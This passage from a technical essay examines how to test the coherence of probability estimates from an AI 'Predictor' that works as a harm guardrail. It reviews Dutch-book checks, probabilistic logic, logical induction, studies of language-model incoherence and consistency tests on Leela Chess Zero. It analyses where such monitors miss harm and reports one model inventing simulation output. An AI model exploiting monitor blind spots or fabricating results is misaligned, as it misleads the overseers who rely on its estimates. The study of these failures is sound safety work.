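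The difference would matter to a guardrail that blocks any action that raises the odds of harm tenfold or more. Suppose the probability of H is 0.0001 if the system abstains. The action raises the odds about sixfold according to Predictor 1, so the guardrail would allow it, but more than a thousandfold according to Predictor 2, so the guardrail would block it.

Adding more questions about z and H would not help. There are four possible combinations of z and H, and any four non-negative numbers that add up to 1 give a coherent answer to every question about z and H. The same reasoning applies to a million statements. A Predictor that computed all its answers from one mistaken distribution would pass every coherence test that didn't include a question with a known answer.

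A coherence test is much more informative when some of the correct answers are known. Suppose reliable records show that 20% of these requests come from hijacked accounts. If a Predictor gives z that probability, and gives H a probability of 0.5 when z is true, then coherence requires it to give H a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so an answer of 0.0006 would now fail.

The two columns could also be Bayesian posteriors from different priors. Passing every test would show that some Bayesian could give those answers, but Scientist AI's target is the posterior from one particular prior and dataset.

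### The available tests

Each law of probability gives a consistency check. The table lists the main ones, with answers about the backup script that would fail them.

| Constraint | What coherence requires | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Data loss 9%, no data loss 80% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Hijacking and data loss 10%, data loss 8% |
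| Entailment | If A implies B, P(A) is no more than P(B) | Loss of the payroll backups 5%, loss of any backups 3% |
| Bayes' rule | New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio | Hijacking 1% at first, then 40% after evidence that is 20 times as likely from a hijacked account |
| Total probability | The average over a latent statement equals the direct answer | Data loss 8.6% averaged, 3% direct |
| Martingale property | Present probability = expected future probability | Data loss 0.7% now, but either 2% or 8.6% after learning the hour of the request |

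Checks that combine more answers give weaker bounds, because the error could be spread across more answers. In the Bayes' rule example, the rule gives 16.8% after the evidence, so the answer of 40% is too high by about 1.2 in log-odds. But the check uses four answers: the two probabilities of hijacking and the probability of the evidence from each type of account. If the error is spread equally across them, each is off by 0.3, or a factor of about 1.35 in the odds. Simple checks such as complement give tighter bounds, but they may miss a conflict that only appears when the Predictor reasons through a latent statement.

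In mathematics, a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and a Bayesian's probability has this property. A Bayesian can expect new evidence to change their probability, but if they expected it to rise or fall on average, they should have adjusted it already. In the backup script example, the probability of harm is about 0.7% before looking at the hour and network of the request. It rises to 8.6% for the roughly 3.6% of requests that fit the suspicious pattern, and falls to about 0.41% for the other 96.4%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, is again 0.7%.

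To test this, one can query the Predictor for its present probability of harm, the probability of each possible observation, and the probability of harm after each observation. Feeding in real observations and checking whether the estimates drift would also measure the data gap. Suppose that 10% of real requests fit the suspicious pattern, but the Predictor assigns that pattern a probability of 3.6%. Its average estimate of harm would rise from 0.7% to about 1.2% even though its answers are coherent, because the martingale property concerns averages under the Predictor's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

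### Checking many answers at once

A set of answers can pass every check on pairs and still be incoherent. Suppose a server failed last night from a single cause, and the Predictor gives a probability of 50% each to an intruder, an operator's mistake and a faulty disk. Any two add up to 100%, which is allowed, but all three add up to 150%, so at least one is too high by about 17 points or more.

A complete test would determine whether any single probability distribution fits all the answers. George Boole posed a version of this problem in 1854. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), several people rediscovered it independently before Nilsson brought it to artificial intelligence.

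Nilsson starts by listing the possible worlds, which are the consistent ways of making each statement true or false. For the statements "A", "if A then B" and "B", there are four:

| Statement | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false | false |
| If A then B | true | false | true | true |
| B | true | false | true | false |

("If A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, as is usual in logic.) The probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. Given a stated probability $\pi_i$ for each statement $S_i$, the task is to find a probability $p_w$ for each world w such that

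$$p_w \ge 0, \qquad \sum_w p_w = 1, \qquad \sum_{w\,:\,S_i \text{ is true in } w} p_w = \pi_i \ \text{ for every } i .$$

The coherence test is a linear programme, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. If a solution exists, the answers are coherent.

The same method limits an unstated probability to the range that is coherent with the known ones, though this range can be wide. If A has a probability of 70% and "if A then B" has a probability of 90%, then B must have a probability between 60% and 90%. The lower limit is the sum of the two probabilities minus 1, and the upper limit is the probability of the conditional.

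Linear programmes are usually easy to solve, but this one can be enormous. Forty unrelated yes-or-no statements have about a trillion possible worlds, and Nilsson acknowledged that realistic problems were usually too large to solve directly.

*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) showed that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. It is that hard because setting every probability to 100% turns it into the satisfiability problem, which is itself NP-complete. It is in NP because a coherent set of answers always has a short proof of coherence. If any distribution fits m stated probabilities, then so does one that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 worlds, and a computer can check that distribution quickly.

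The problem stays NP-complete even if each stated probability concerns at most two basic statements. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove this with a puzzle about a network of points joined by lines, where the aim is to colour each point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. They give each point a probability of one third for each colour. They also state with certainty that no point has two colours and that no two joined points share one.

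If these probabilities are coherent, any world with a positive probability is a solution to the puzzle. Conversely, rotating the colours of a solution gives three versions of it, and assigning each a probability of one third gives a coherent distribution. So the probabilities are coherent exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Each requirement looks easy to satisfy on its own, but checking whether all of them can be satisfied together can take an enormous search.

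The problem is easier if each requirement links at most two statements and the links form a tree, with no loops. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that a computer can solve such cases in polynomial time. Conditional probabilities, which the Explainer's method uses constantly, can make the problem harder. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* reports that if requirements can combine probabilities with different conditions, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder than NP.

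Linear programming also supplies the missing half of de Finetti's theorem. By a standard result called duality, if no distribution over worlds fits the stated probabilities, there must be a Dutch book, a combination of tickets that the forecaster would buy for a positive price but that is worth nothing or less in every world. The approach of Georgakopoulos and colleagues amounts to searching for a Dutch book. Each step involves finding a world where the true statements in a weighted set have the greatest total weight, which is itself an NP-complete problem in general.

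A tester has limited computation too, so failing to find a Dutch book after many attempts does not establish that the answers are coherent. Similarly, a Predictor's failure to find a cause of harm does not establish that an action is safe.

### Measuring the degree of inconsistency

Real Predictors will never be perfectly coherent, so a measure of how incoherent they are is useful. Oliver Richardson, a co-author of the 2026 paper on Scientist AI, developed one for probabilistic dependency graphs, in which nodes are variables and each arrow carries a probability distribution for one variable given another. These distributions may contradict each other, and each has a weight β for how much confidence to place in it.

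As Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, defines it, the inconsistency of a graph is the smallest weighted disagreement between its arrows and any single joint distribution μ:

$$\inf_{\mu} \ \sum_{L} \beta_L \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\, D\big(\mu(Y \mid x)\ \|\ p_L(Y \mid x)\big) .$$

Here $p_L(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution on arrow L, and D is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are the same. If one distribution fits every arrow, the inconsistency is zero.

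The Predictor's direct answer for data loss was 3%, and its averaged answer was 8.6%. With equal confidence in each of its answers, the inconsistency is about 0.015. The joint distribution that achieves this minimum gives data loss a probability of 5.1%, which is halfway between the two figures in log-odds. More confidence in the answers behind the average would move this probability towards 8.6%.

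This measure can be small even when a disagreement about a rare harm is large. If the direct answer is 0.01% and the averaged answer is 1%, they differ by a factor of a hundred, but the inconsistency is only about 0.008, about half that of the 3% and 8.6% pair. This is because relative entropy averages over cases, and nearly all cases are harmless under both answers. A tester who cares about harm would have to give such questions much more weight or compare the log-odds directly.

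Richardson proves that adding arrows or increasing confidence never reduces the inconsistency. So a low score may mean only that the tester asked few questions, and scores for different Predictors are comparable only if the questions and weights are the same.

His main result is that many ordinary training losses are special cases of this measure. Suppose a graph contains a forecast of a 5% chance of rain and the certain fact that it rained. The inconsistency is −ln 0.05, about 3.0, the usual machine-learning penalty for giving a low probability to something that happened. Averaging this penalty over a dataset gives cross-entropy, the standard loss for training language models, apart from a constant that depends only on the data. So a single measure can include both a model's disagreement with the data and the disagreement among its own answers.

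Bengio and colleagues draw on this work when they describe Scientist AI's training as removing epistemic inconsistencies. The work also explains how such training could target the posterior, even though coherence alone does not. A graph that contained the prior and the whole dataset, with full confidence in both, would conflict with any answers except the posterior's. Predictor 1 and Predictor 2 are each self-consistent, but at most one of them can be consistent with the prior and the data. Consistency checks on a finished Predictor usually leave out the prior and the data.

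Bengio and colleagues argue that a plausible-looking explanation that does not support its conclusion must violate some consistency constraint, so the training objective penalises it. This applies to an explanation whose steps do not add up to its answer. It does not apply to Predictor 1, whose steps do add up but start from a probability of 0.001 for hijacking. To correct that, the objective would have to detect the conflict with the prior and the data, and finding the smallest disagreement over all joint distributions is at least as hard as Nilsson's problem. In practice, training has to rely on a sample of the possible conflicts. (What happens when developers train existing models to be more consistent is a separate question.)

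### Coherence for reasoners with limited computation

Full coherence is also an unreasonable standard for a reasoner with limited computation, because it requires certainty about everything that logic settles. If A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would be sensible to give a 7 a probability of 10%, but that estimate is incoherent.

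The program with the encrypted payload is similar. If the Predictor answers 20%, someone who has the key and knows the payload is harmful can buy tickets for $0.20 that are certain to pay $1.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard for such reasoners. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A ticket on a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. A slow process publishes a few more proofs each day. Traders are computer programs that read the prices so far and place orders. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n is at most a polynomial in n.

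A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one ticket a day, and every purchase after the proof appears makes a sure 50 cents. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. This condition rules out only the Dutch books that a computer can find with a reasonable amount of work.

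Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. Each day it simulates a growing mixture of traders and sets prices at which the mixture can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. The mixture's total gains therefore stay below a dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the mixture could too, so this limit means that no efficient trader can exploit it.

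Much of what people want from a limited reasoner follows from this one requirement:

- The prices of each statement settle down, and the prices they settle on are coherent.
- If a simple program can generate a sequence of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, even if the proofs are far too long to have appeared by then.
- If the digits of π are in fact hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches $0.10.
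- A version of the martingale property holds: for statements that a simple program can generate, the present price approaches the expected future price. This covers changes of mind that come from further thinking as well as those that come from new evidence.

All these results concern what happens eventually. Suppose the market prices two exclusive statements at $0.60 each, every day for the first million days. A trader who sells one pair a day makes at least $200,000, but if the prices then become coherent, the profit stops growing. Because the profit is finite, the market can still be a logical inductor. Its prices on any finite number of days can be anything. A real Predictor answers a finite number of questions, so no record of its answers could show whether it meets the standard.

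There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computer program can take any provable statement and name a day after which its price will stay within a given distance of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any statement is provable. One could search for a proof while also watching for the price to be too low after the named day, and one of the two would always happen. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this for theories rich enough to describe computation. The result covers all provable statements together, so narrower classes could still have useful rates of convergence, but the paper doesn't give any. It describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

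A tester can give a trading program a fixed amount of computation and a fixed list of questions, then record how much it earns by betting against the Predictor, rather than ask whether any Dutch book exists. Researchers have built a measure along these lines for language models' forecasts. A Predictor that loses little to a strong trader has no inconsistencies that are easy to find.

We would learn little from that about the encrypted payload, however. If a fifth of such payloads are harmful and no efficient program can identify them, no efficient trader can make money from a price of $0.20. The price is reasonable for anyone without the key, and related answers can be coherent in every way a tester can check. For a harmful payload, the compute gap is still about 80 percentage points.

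## Experiments on questions with computable answers

Researchers can measure the compute gap directly if they write the questions themselves. They choose the prior and the rules that generate the evidence, calculate the exact probabilities, and compare a model's answers with those probabilities. These questions are much simpler than a real question about harm, but the comparison shows how large the gap can be and whether a consistency check would have detected it.

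### The Latent Coherence study

In October 2026, Potash compared direct and averaged answers from seven language models. Each model received the same 1,590 prompts, and the study cost a little over $200.

One item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Three sources have reported on the plant, and one, the Vigoum Gazette, says it will stay open. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55% of the time. The prompt gives the overall share of careful sources and a table of past reports, but it leaves out whether the Gazette is careful, which is the latent variable.

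The base rate and the other two reports make closure about 42% likely. If the Gazette is careful, its report divides the odds of closure by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and the probability falls to 11.4%. If it is careless, the report divides the odds by only about 1.2, and the probability falls to 37.4%. Given all the evidence, the Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful, so the probability of closure is

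$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307 .$$

The model gets five separate questions: whether the plant will close, whether the Gazette is careful, whether it is careless, and whether the plant will close in each of those two cases. A model that answered the last four correctly but gave 25% for the first would have a residual of −0.28 in log-odds.

Other items involve a broken pump with three possible faults, or a claim that is true only if several smaller claims are all true. Some items give every number, while others describe the evidence in words such as "usually", so the model has to supply its own numbers. The table gives the main results. All columns except the last are in log-odds, and an asterisk marks persistent incoherence that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

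| Model | Mean residual | Persistent incoherence | Rewording noise | Mean error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
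| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The direct and averaged answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The models did best on plain calculations. Haiku's mean residual was 0.02 or less on pump and news items that stated every number, but 0.80 on compound claims with verbal evidence.

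Potash estimated persistent incoherence from the items that he had asked in three wordings. If σ² is the average variance between wordings and $\bar r$ is an item's mean residual over the three, then

$$(\text{persistent incoherence})^2 = \text{average of } \bar r^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3} .$$

The subtraction is necessary because averaging three noisy answers leaves some of the noise. Even if Haiku's underlying judgments were perfectly coherent, its rewording noise of 0.64 would leave the three-wording averages about 0.37 away from zero.

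Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but GLM's is mostly noise from rewording, while much of Gemini's persists in every wording. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and badly off on a few, so its persistent figure, a root mean square, is larger than its mean residual. In most models the inconsistencies varied in direction from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them.

These persistence estimates are rough because they rest on 83 comparisons from only 57 items. Opus's estimate is zero, but the 95% interval runs up to 0.14, so the data do not show that Opus is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol in this respect.

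### Residuals as a sign of error

Because Potash knew the right answers, he could check whether incoherent answers were also less accurate, and in every model they were. The rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. Where the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where it was below 0.1.

Part of this correlation is mechanical, because if the direct and averaged answers differ by 0.5, at least one must be off by 0.25 or more, by the lower-bound argument for incoherent answers. Which answer was closer to the truth depended on the model. When the two were far apart, the averaged answer was closer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

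A model could also have a small residual but a sizeable error. GPT-6.1 Sol's mean residual was 0.08, while its mean error was 0.34. Much of that error came from verbal items, where a model can be wrong only because it attaches a different number to "usually" than Potash did. On items that state every number, the error is a true compute gap, and it averaged 0.09 over the seven models, or about two percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

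LawZero expects averaging over latent statements to improve the Predictor's answers. For these language models, the averaged answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging reduced the mean error for only three models, by at most 0.07. However, Potash had chosen the latent variables, and nobody had trained these models to reason through them.

Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent either. Of the seven models compared, the two most coherent used the fewest reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer). These models differ in many other ways, but even when a single model answered the same question worded three ways, its answers were no more or less coherent for wordings that prompted more reasoning.

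Potash kept only items whose target and latent probabilities were between 10% and 90%, since coherence would be trivial near 0 or 1. He also treated answers below 1% as 1% and answers above 99% as 99%. When he moved these limits to 0.1% and 99.9%, Gemini's mean residual rose from 0.26 to 0.37. So the main results could hide large inconsistencies in extreme answers, and they provide little evidence about harm probabilities far below 1%.

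### Simple identities in older and newer models

The models Potash tested nearly always passed simpler checks. Their probabilities for the possible states of a latent variable typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. They also did well on questions about cause and effect, with one exception. DeepSeek had a table of 300 batteries from two production lines and had to estimate what percentage would keep their capacity if technicians charged all of them slowly. It answered 67.35%, the rate among batteries that technicians had charged slowly. Most of those came from the line with the better results, so this rate was higher than the correct answer of 60.5%. When asked for each part of the calculation separately, DeepSeek gave the correct figure.

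Older models were less reliable. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B),$$
$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

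When people answer such questions, $Z_1$ averages close to zero, but $Z_3$, which has one more positive term than negative, is too high. Sums with two extra positive terms are too high by about twice as much. The language models showed the same pattern, with smaller deviations in larger models.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. It supposes that a person estimates an underlying probability θ by imagining N cases and then combines the result with a prior centred on 50%. If β is the strength of that prior, the average answer is

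$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta} .$$

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. The 0.1 is added to every answer. It cancels in $Z_1$, which has two positive and two negative terms, but not in $Z_3$, which therefore averages 0.1 instead of zero. The stated probabilities can thus be incoherent even when the underlying ones are coherent.

A distortion like this would be serious for a guardrail that compares log-odds. Underlying probabilities of 0.9% and 0.01%, whose odds differ about ninetyfold, would become 10.7% and 10.0%, whose odds differ by only about 8%. The guardrail would therefore detect almost no added risk.

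The evidence for this explanation is limited because a rival theory, in which people reason correctly but with random noise, predicts the same patterns. Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian Sampler because of an argument that next-word prediction amounts to implicit Bayesian inference. But the argument depends on the assumption that word order does not matter, and they accept that this may not hold for real text.

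Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, also warn that a failure may reflect the phrasing of the question or the method of evaluation instead of a lack of ability. For example, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. The average discrepancy for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.293 when the probability came from the first word of its answer, but 0.122 when the model stated a number. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for typed questions directly, did better at 0.064, but its probabilities for three options that covered all the possibilities added up to about 1.14.

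Asking related questions in separate chats, where the model can't see its earlier answers, is a much stricter test of coherence than asking them in one conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for sets of related forecasts. With separate chats, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of check. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Counting Dutch books also treats a discrepancy of one percentage point the same as one of thirty, which may partly explain why these results look worse than Potash's.

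### Predictions that drift without new evidence

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to the network. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some have proposed that it is approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* using the martingale property, the rule that a Bayesian's present probability equals their expected future probability.

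Suppose a model is given 50 flips of a biased coin and puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 30%. It then generates more flips one at a time, each based on all the flips before it. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so if the model repeats this many times, about 30% of the continuations should have heads at the first generated flip, and also at the twenty-fifth or the hundredth. If the share drifts at later flips, the model's own output has shifted its predictions.

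After seeing 50 real coin flips, most of the models in the study, which included GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, stayed close to a reference Bayesian model when they invented 25 more. GPT-4 deviated from it on two of the three coins. Deviations were more common when the models invented 100 flips. Most models also failed a version of the test with bell-curve data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one with invented patients described in words. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than that of a Bayesian model as they saw more flips.

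Falck and colleagues point out that long sequences are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. But they also note that such errors would matter if a company halfway through a drug trial used a model to fill in the missing patients and stopped the trial early based on the result. If the model drifts, its forecast for a patient could depend on whether it filled in that patient first or last.

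Later work has qualified the negative result. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that models behave like Bayesians on average across orderings of the evidence, even if not for any one ordering. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its previous answers in context. The model's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently generated answers into the prompt removed most of the drift.

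Stabilising is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the model stabilises because it uses its earlier answers as a summary of its own uncertainty. If so, a model that started from a bad estimate could settle on a bad one.

### Updates that are too large or too small

The martingale property also gives a test for updates on real evidence. The *Martingale Score* (2025) is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in belief from the prior belief. A Bayesian should score zero. Someone who typically moves from 80% to 85% and from 20% to 15% would score about 0.17. A positive score indicates entrenchment, and a negative one indicates overreaction to new data.

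*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this score to language models choosing laboratory experiments. It found that the models discarded most of their initial beliefs after the first batch of results, rather than becoming entrenched, and updated more reasonably after that. A second language model had to infer these beliefs from the written reasoning, so some of the measured change could be that model's error.

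Coin experiments allow a cleaner comparison. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models often start with a biased prior about the coin but then update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the error came from the prior, and enough flips could correct it. For a harm estimate, there may not be that much evidence, in which case a bad prior would remain.

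Larger models seem to update more consistently, but this depends on how updating is measured. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a coefficient that correlates a model's actual updates with the updates its own probabilities imply. Larger and more capable models scored higher across five families. However, a correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the updates, so a model that doubled every update could still get a perfect score. *BayesBench* (2026), which compares the probabilities themselves with exact posteriors, found that larger models can react too strongly to coin flips and give predictions that are too extreme.

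The opposite error, updating too little, can develop over time. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B played repeated games against an opponent. Its updates were about the right size in early rounds but too small later. A monitor that follows an agent through a long task could similarly become slow to recognise danger, though Llama 3.1 70B is an older model without the reasoning training that newer ones have.

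### Language models compared with an exact posterior

Filbry and colleagues also built ProteinWorld, a game in which a model identifies one of eight fictional protein classes from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt contains the prior and the exact probability distributions that generate the results, so the posterior can be computed from the prompt. Any difference between that posterior and the model's answer is a compute gap.

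Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested did poorly. The newer ones often picked the right class but gave it far too much or too little probability. By the end of the game, the models gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the three newer models came very close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

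This does not contradict Potash's finding about reasoning length, because Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Potash's models all reasoned, in varying amounts.

A harder version of the game has no formula for the posterior, so the player has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint, but it had no way to run a simulation. It invented the output of one, and its answers were far from the posterior. When Filbry and colleagues gave it a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and its answers nearly matched the posterior.

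So more computation can close the gap when a model knows the right method and has the tools to carry it out. The failure without tools is a worry for guardrails because a number from an invented simulation looks just like one from a real simulation. ProteinWorld also supplies the whole probabilistic model in the prompt, but for a question such as whether a script will destroy needed data, much of the difficulty is working out which causes to consider.

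### Networks trained in small worlds

Researchers can choose the prior that a small network learns, whereas nobody can write down the prior that a language model learned from its training text. They repeatedly draw a hidden rule from a known prior, generate a sequence from that rule, and train the network to predict each next item. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the best possible predictor is the exact Bayesian one. These networks start from random weights and have the posterior as their training target, so they resemble LawZero's Predictor more closely than language models do.

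Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such set-ups "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, the hidden rule matches each of 20 symbols to a different partner. After 17 matches only three partners remain, so the next symbol has a one-third chance of matching each. About 2.4 billion billion rules are possible, far too many for the network to memorise. The paper compares the network's uncertainty with the exact value, measuring both in bits (a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty). A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 2.67 million parameters was off by 0.003 bits on average.

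A second task involves a machine that moves at random between five hidden states and emits one of five symbols at each step. The network receives the rules and has to track the machine's state from the symbols. Agarwal and colleagues trained the network on sequences of 20 steps and tested it on longer ones. They also trained a variant whose top two layers lacked attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier parts of a sequence.

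| Average error in bits | 20 steps (as in training) | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.029 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

The full transformer's error grew more than 150-fold between 20 and 30 steps but remained small. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth as evidence that the network had learned a general method. The variant's error at 50 steps amounted to almost complete failure, since uncertainty over five symbols can't exceed about 2.3 bits. At 20 steps, its error was less than 0.002 bits. A tester who used only sequences of the training length would have rated both networks as nearly exact.

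Network size predicted accuracy poorly. Another transformer with about 2.7 million parameters, trained for a comparison between designs, had an error of 0.049 bits on the same 20-step task, roughly 650 times that of the previous one. An LSTM, an older kind of network, was off by 0.009 bits on the matching task but by 0.41 bits on the machine task. A small compute gap on one kind of inference is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on another. These comparisons do not measure how quickly the gap closes as a network grows, a rate that LawZero's convergence assumption does not specify.

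The gap was also larger when the hidden rule was a set of continuous quantities. On a task involving fitting a line to noisy data, the transformer's relative entropy from the exact answer was 0.034 nats. For a yes-or-no question, that would be like answering 43% when the posterior is 30%.

A network can also weigh evidence differently when sequences are longer or shorter than those it was trained on. *Universal priors* (2026) trained a transformer to estimate many unknown quantities at once and found that, at the lengths used in training, it was very close to the exact Bayesian estimator under its training prior. At other lengths, it behaved as if it had raised the likelihood of the data to some power α before applying Bayes' rule. If α were 0.5, the suspicious 3 a.m. request would multiply the odds of hijacking by about 4.5 instead of 20, raising the probability from 1% to about 4% instead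 of 16.8%.

### Matching predictions with different beliefs

Two forecasters can match perfectly on single predictions and still disagree about combinations of outcomes. Suppose one is sure that a coin is fair, and the other thinks that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both give the next flip a 50% chance of heads, but the first gives two heads in a row a 25% chance, and the second gives it 50%.

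In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), Aswadi, Ma and Wei therefore try to recover a network's whole posterior. They have the network continue a sequence of coin flips many times and record the share of heads in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares approximates the network's posterior over the coin's probability of heads. For a simple coin task, the recovered prior and posterior were both close to the exact ones.

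They then trained networks on a limited number of hidden rules, such as particular mixtures of coloured balls in urns. If a network has trained on draws from only 32 urns, the exact posterior under its training prior assigns probability only to those 32 mixtures. Partway through training, though, the network behaved as if any mixture were possible. With further training, it specialised in those 32.

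The further training reduced the compute gap but would have made predictions worse for a user with a different urn. With many more urns, the networks ended up closer to the posterior that allows any mixture, even though their training still favoured the narrower posterior.

On line-fitting problems from outside the training set, a network's recovered beliefs matched neither posterior. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network had departed from both or their method had failed. The method relies on the network's predictions roughly satisfying the martingale property, which is hard to confirm. Other researchers have tested for this property in TabPFN, a widely used network that makes predictions from small tables of data and was trained on synthetic datasets in much the same way. According to Aswadi and colleagues, those tests need so many samples that the results have so far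 been inconclusive.

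## Checks on forecasts and chess evaluations whose true values are unknown

For most questions about the future, nobody can calculate the right probability, but a tester can still look for answers that contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) did this with chess engines, language models that forecast events, and models that make legal judgments.

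### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human, rates positions from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Even a beginner can name pairs of positions that should have the same rating. Swapping the colours of the two sides should not change the rating, nor should rotating or reflecting the board if there are no pawns and no castling. The rating should also stay the same after a player's only legal move, and barely change after the move Leela recommends.

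Leela's ratings usually satisfied these rules. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
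| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale. The rates for rotated and reflected boards are high partly because of the test's design. These boards have no pawns, which is rare in master games, and Fluri and colleagues generated them at random. They also recorded the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections. The other checks used positions from a database of real games.

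Some contradictions reflected serious mistakes. In a position from one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

Leela plays better when it examines more positions before answering. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 positions, reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, and the trend was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, a thousandfold reduction in failures would take roughly 2,000 to 500,000 times as much search. LawZero's convergence assumption gives no comparable rate for the Predictor.

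Fluri and colleagues also compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined boards to make the contradictions larger. When Leela examined 1,600 positions, random sampling found a difference above 0.5 on 0.05% of boards. Three runs of the genetic algorithm found such differences on 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% of boards.

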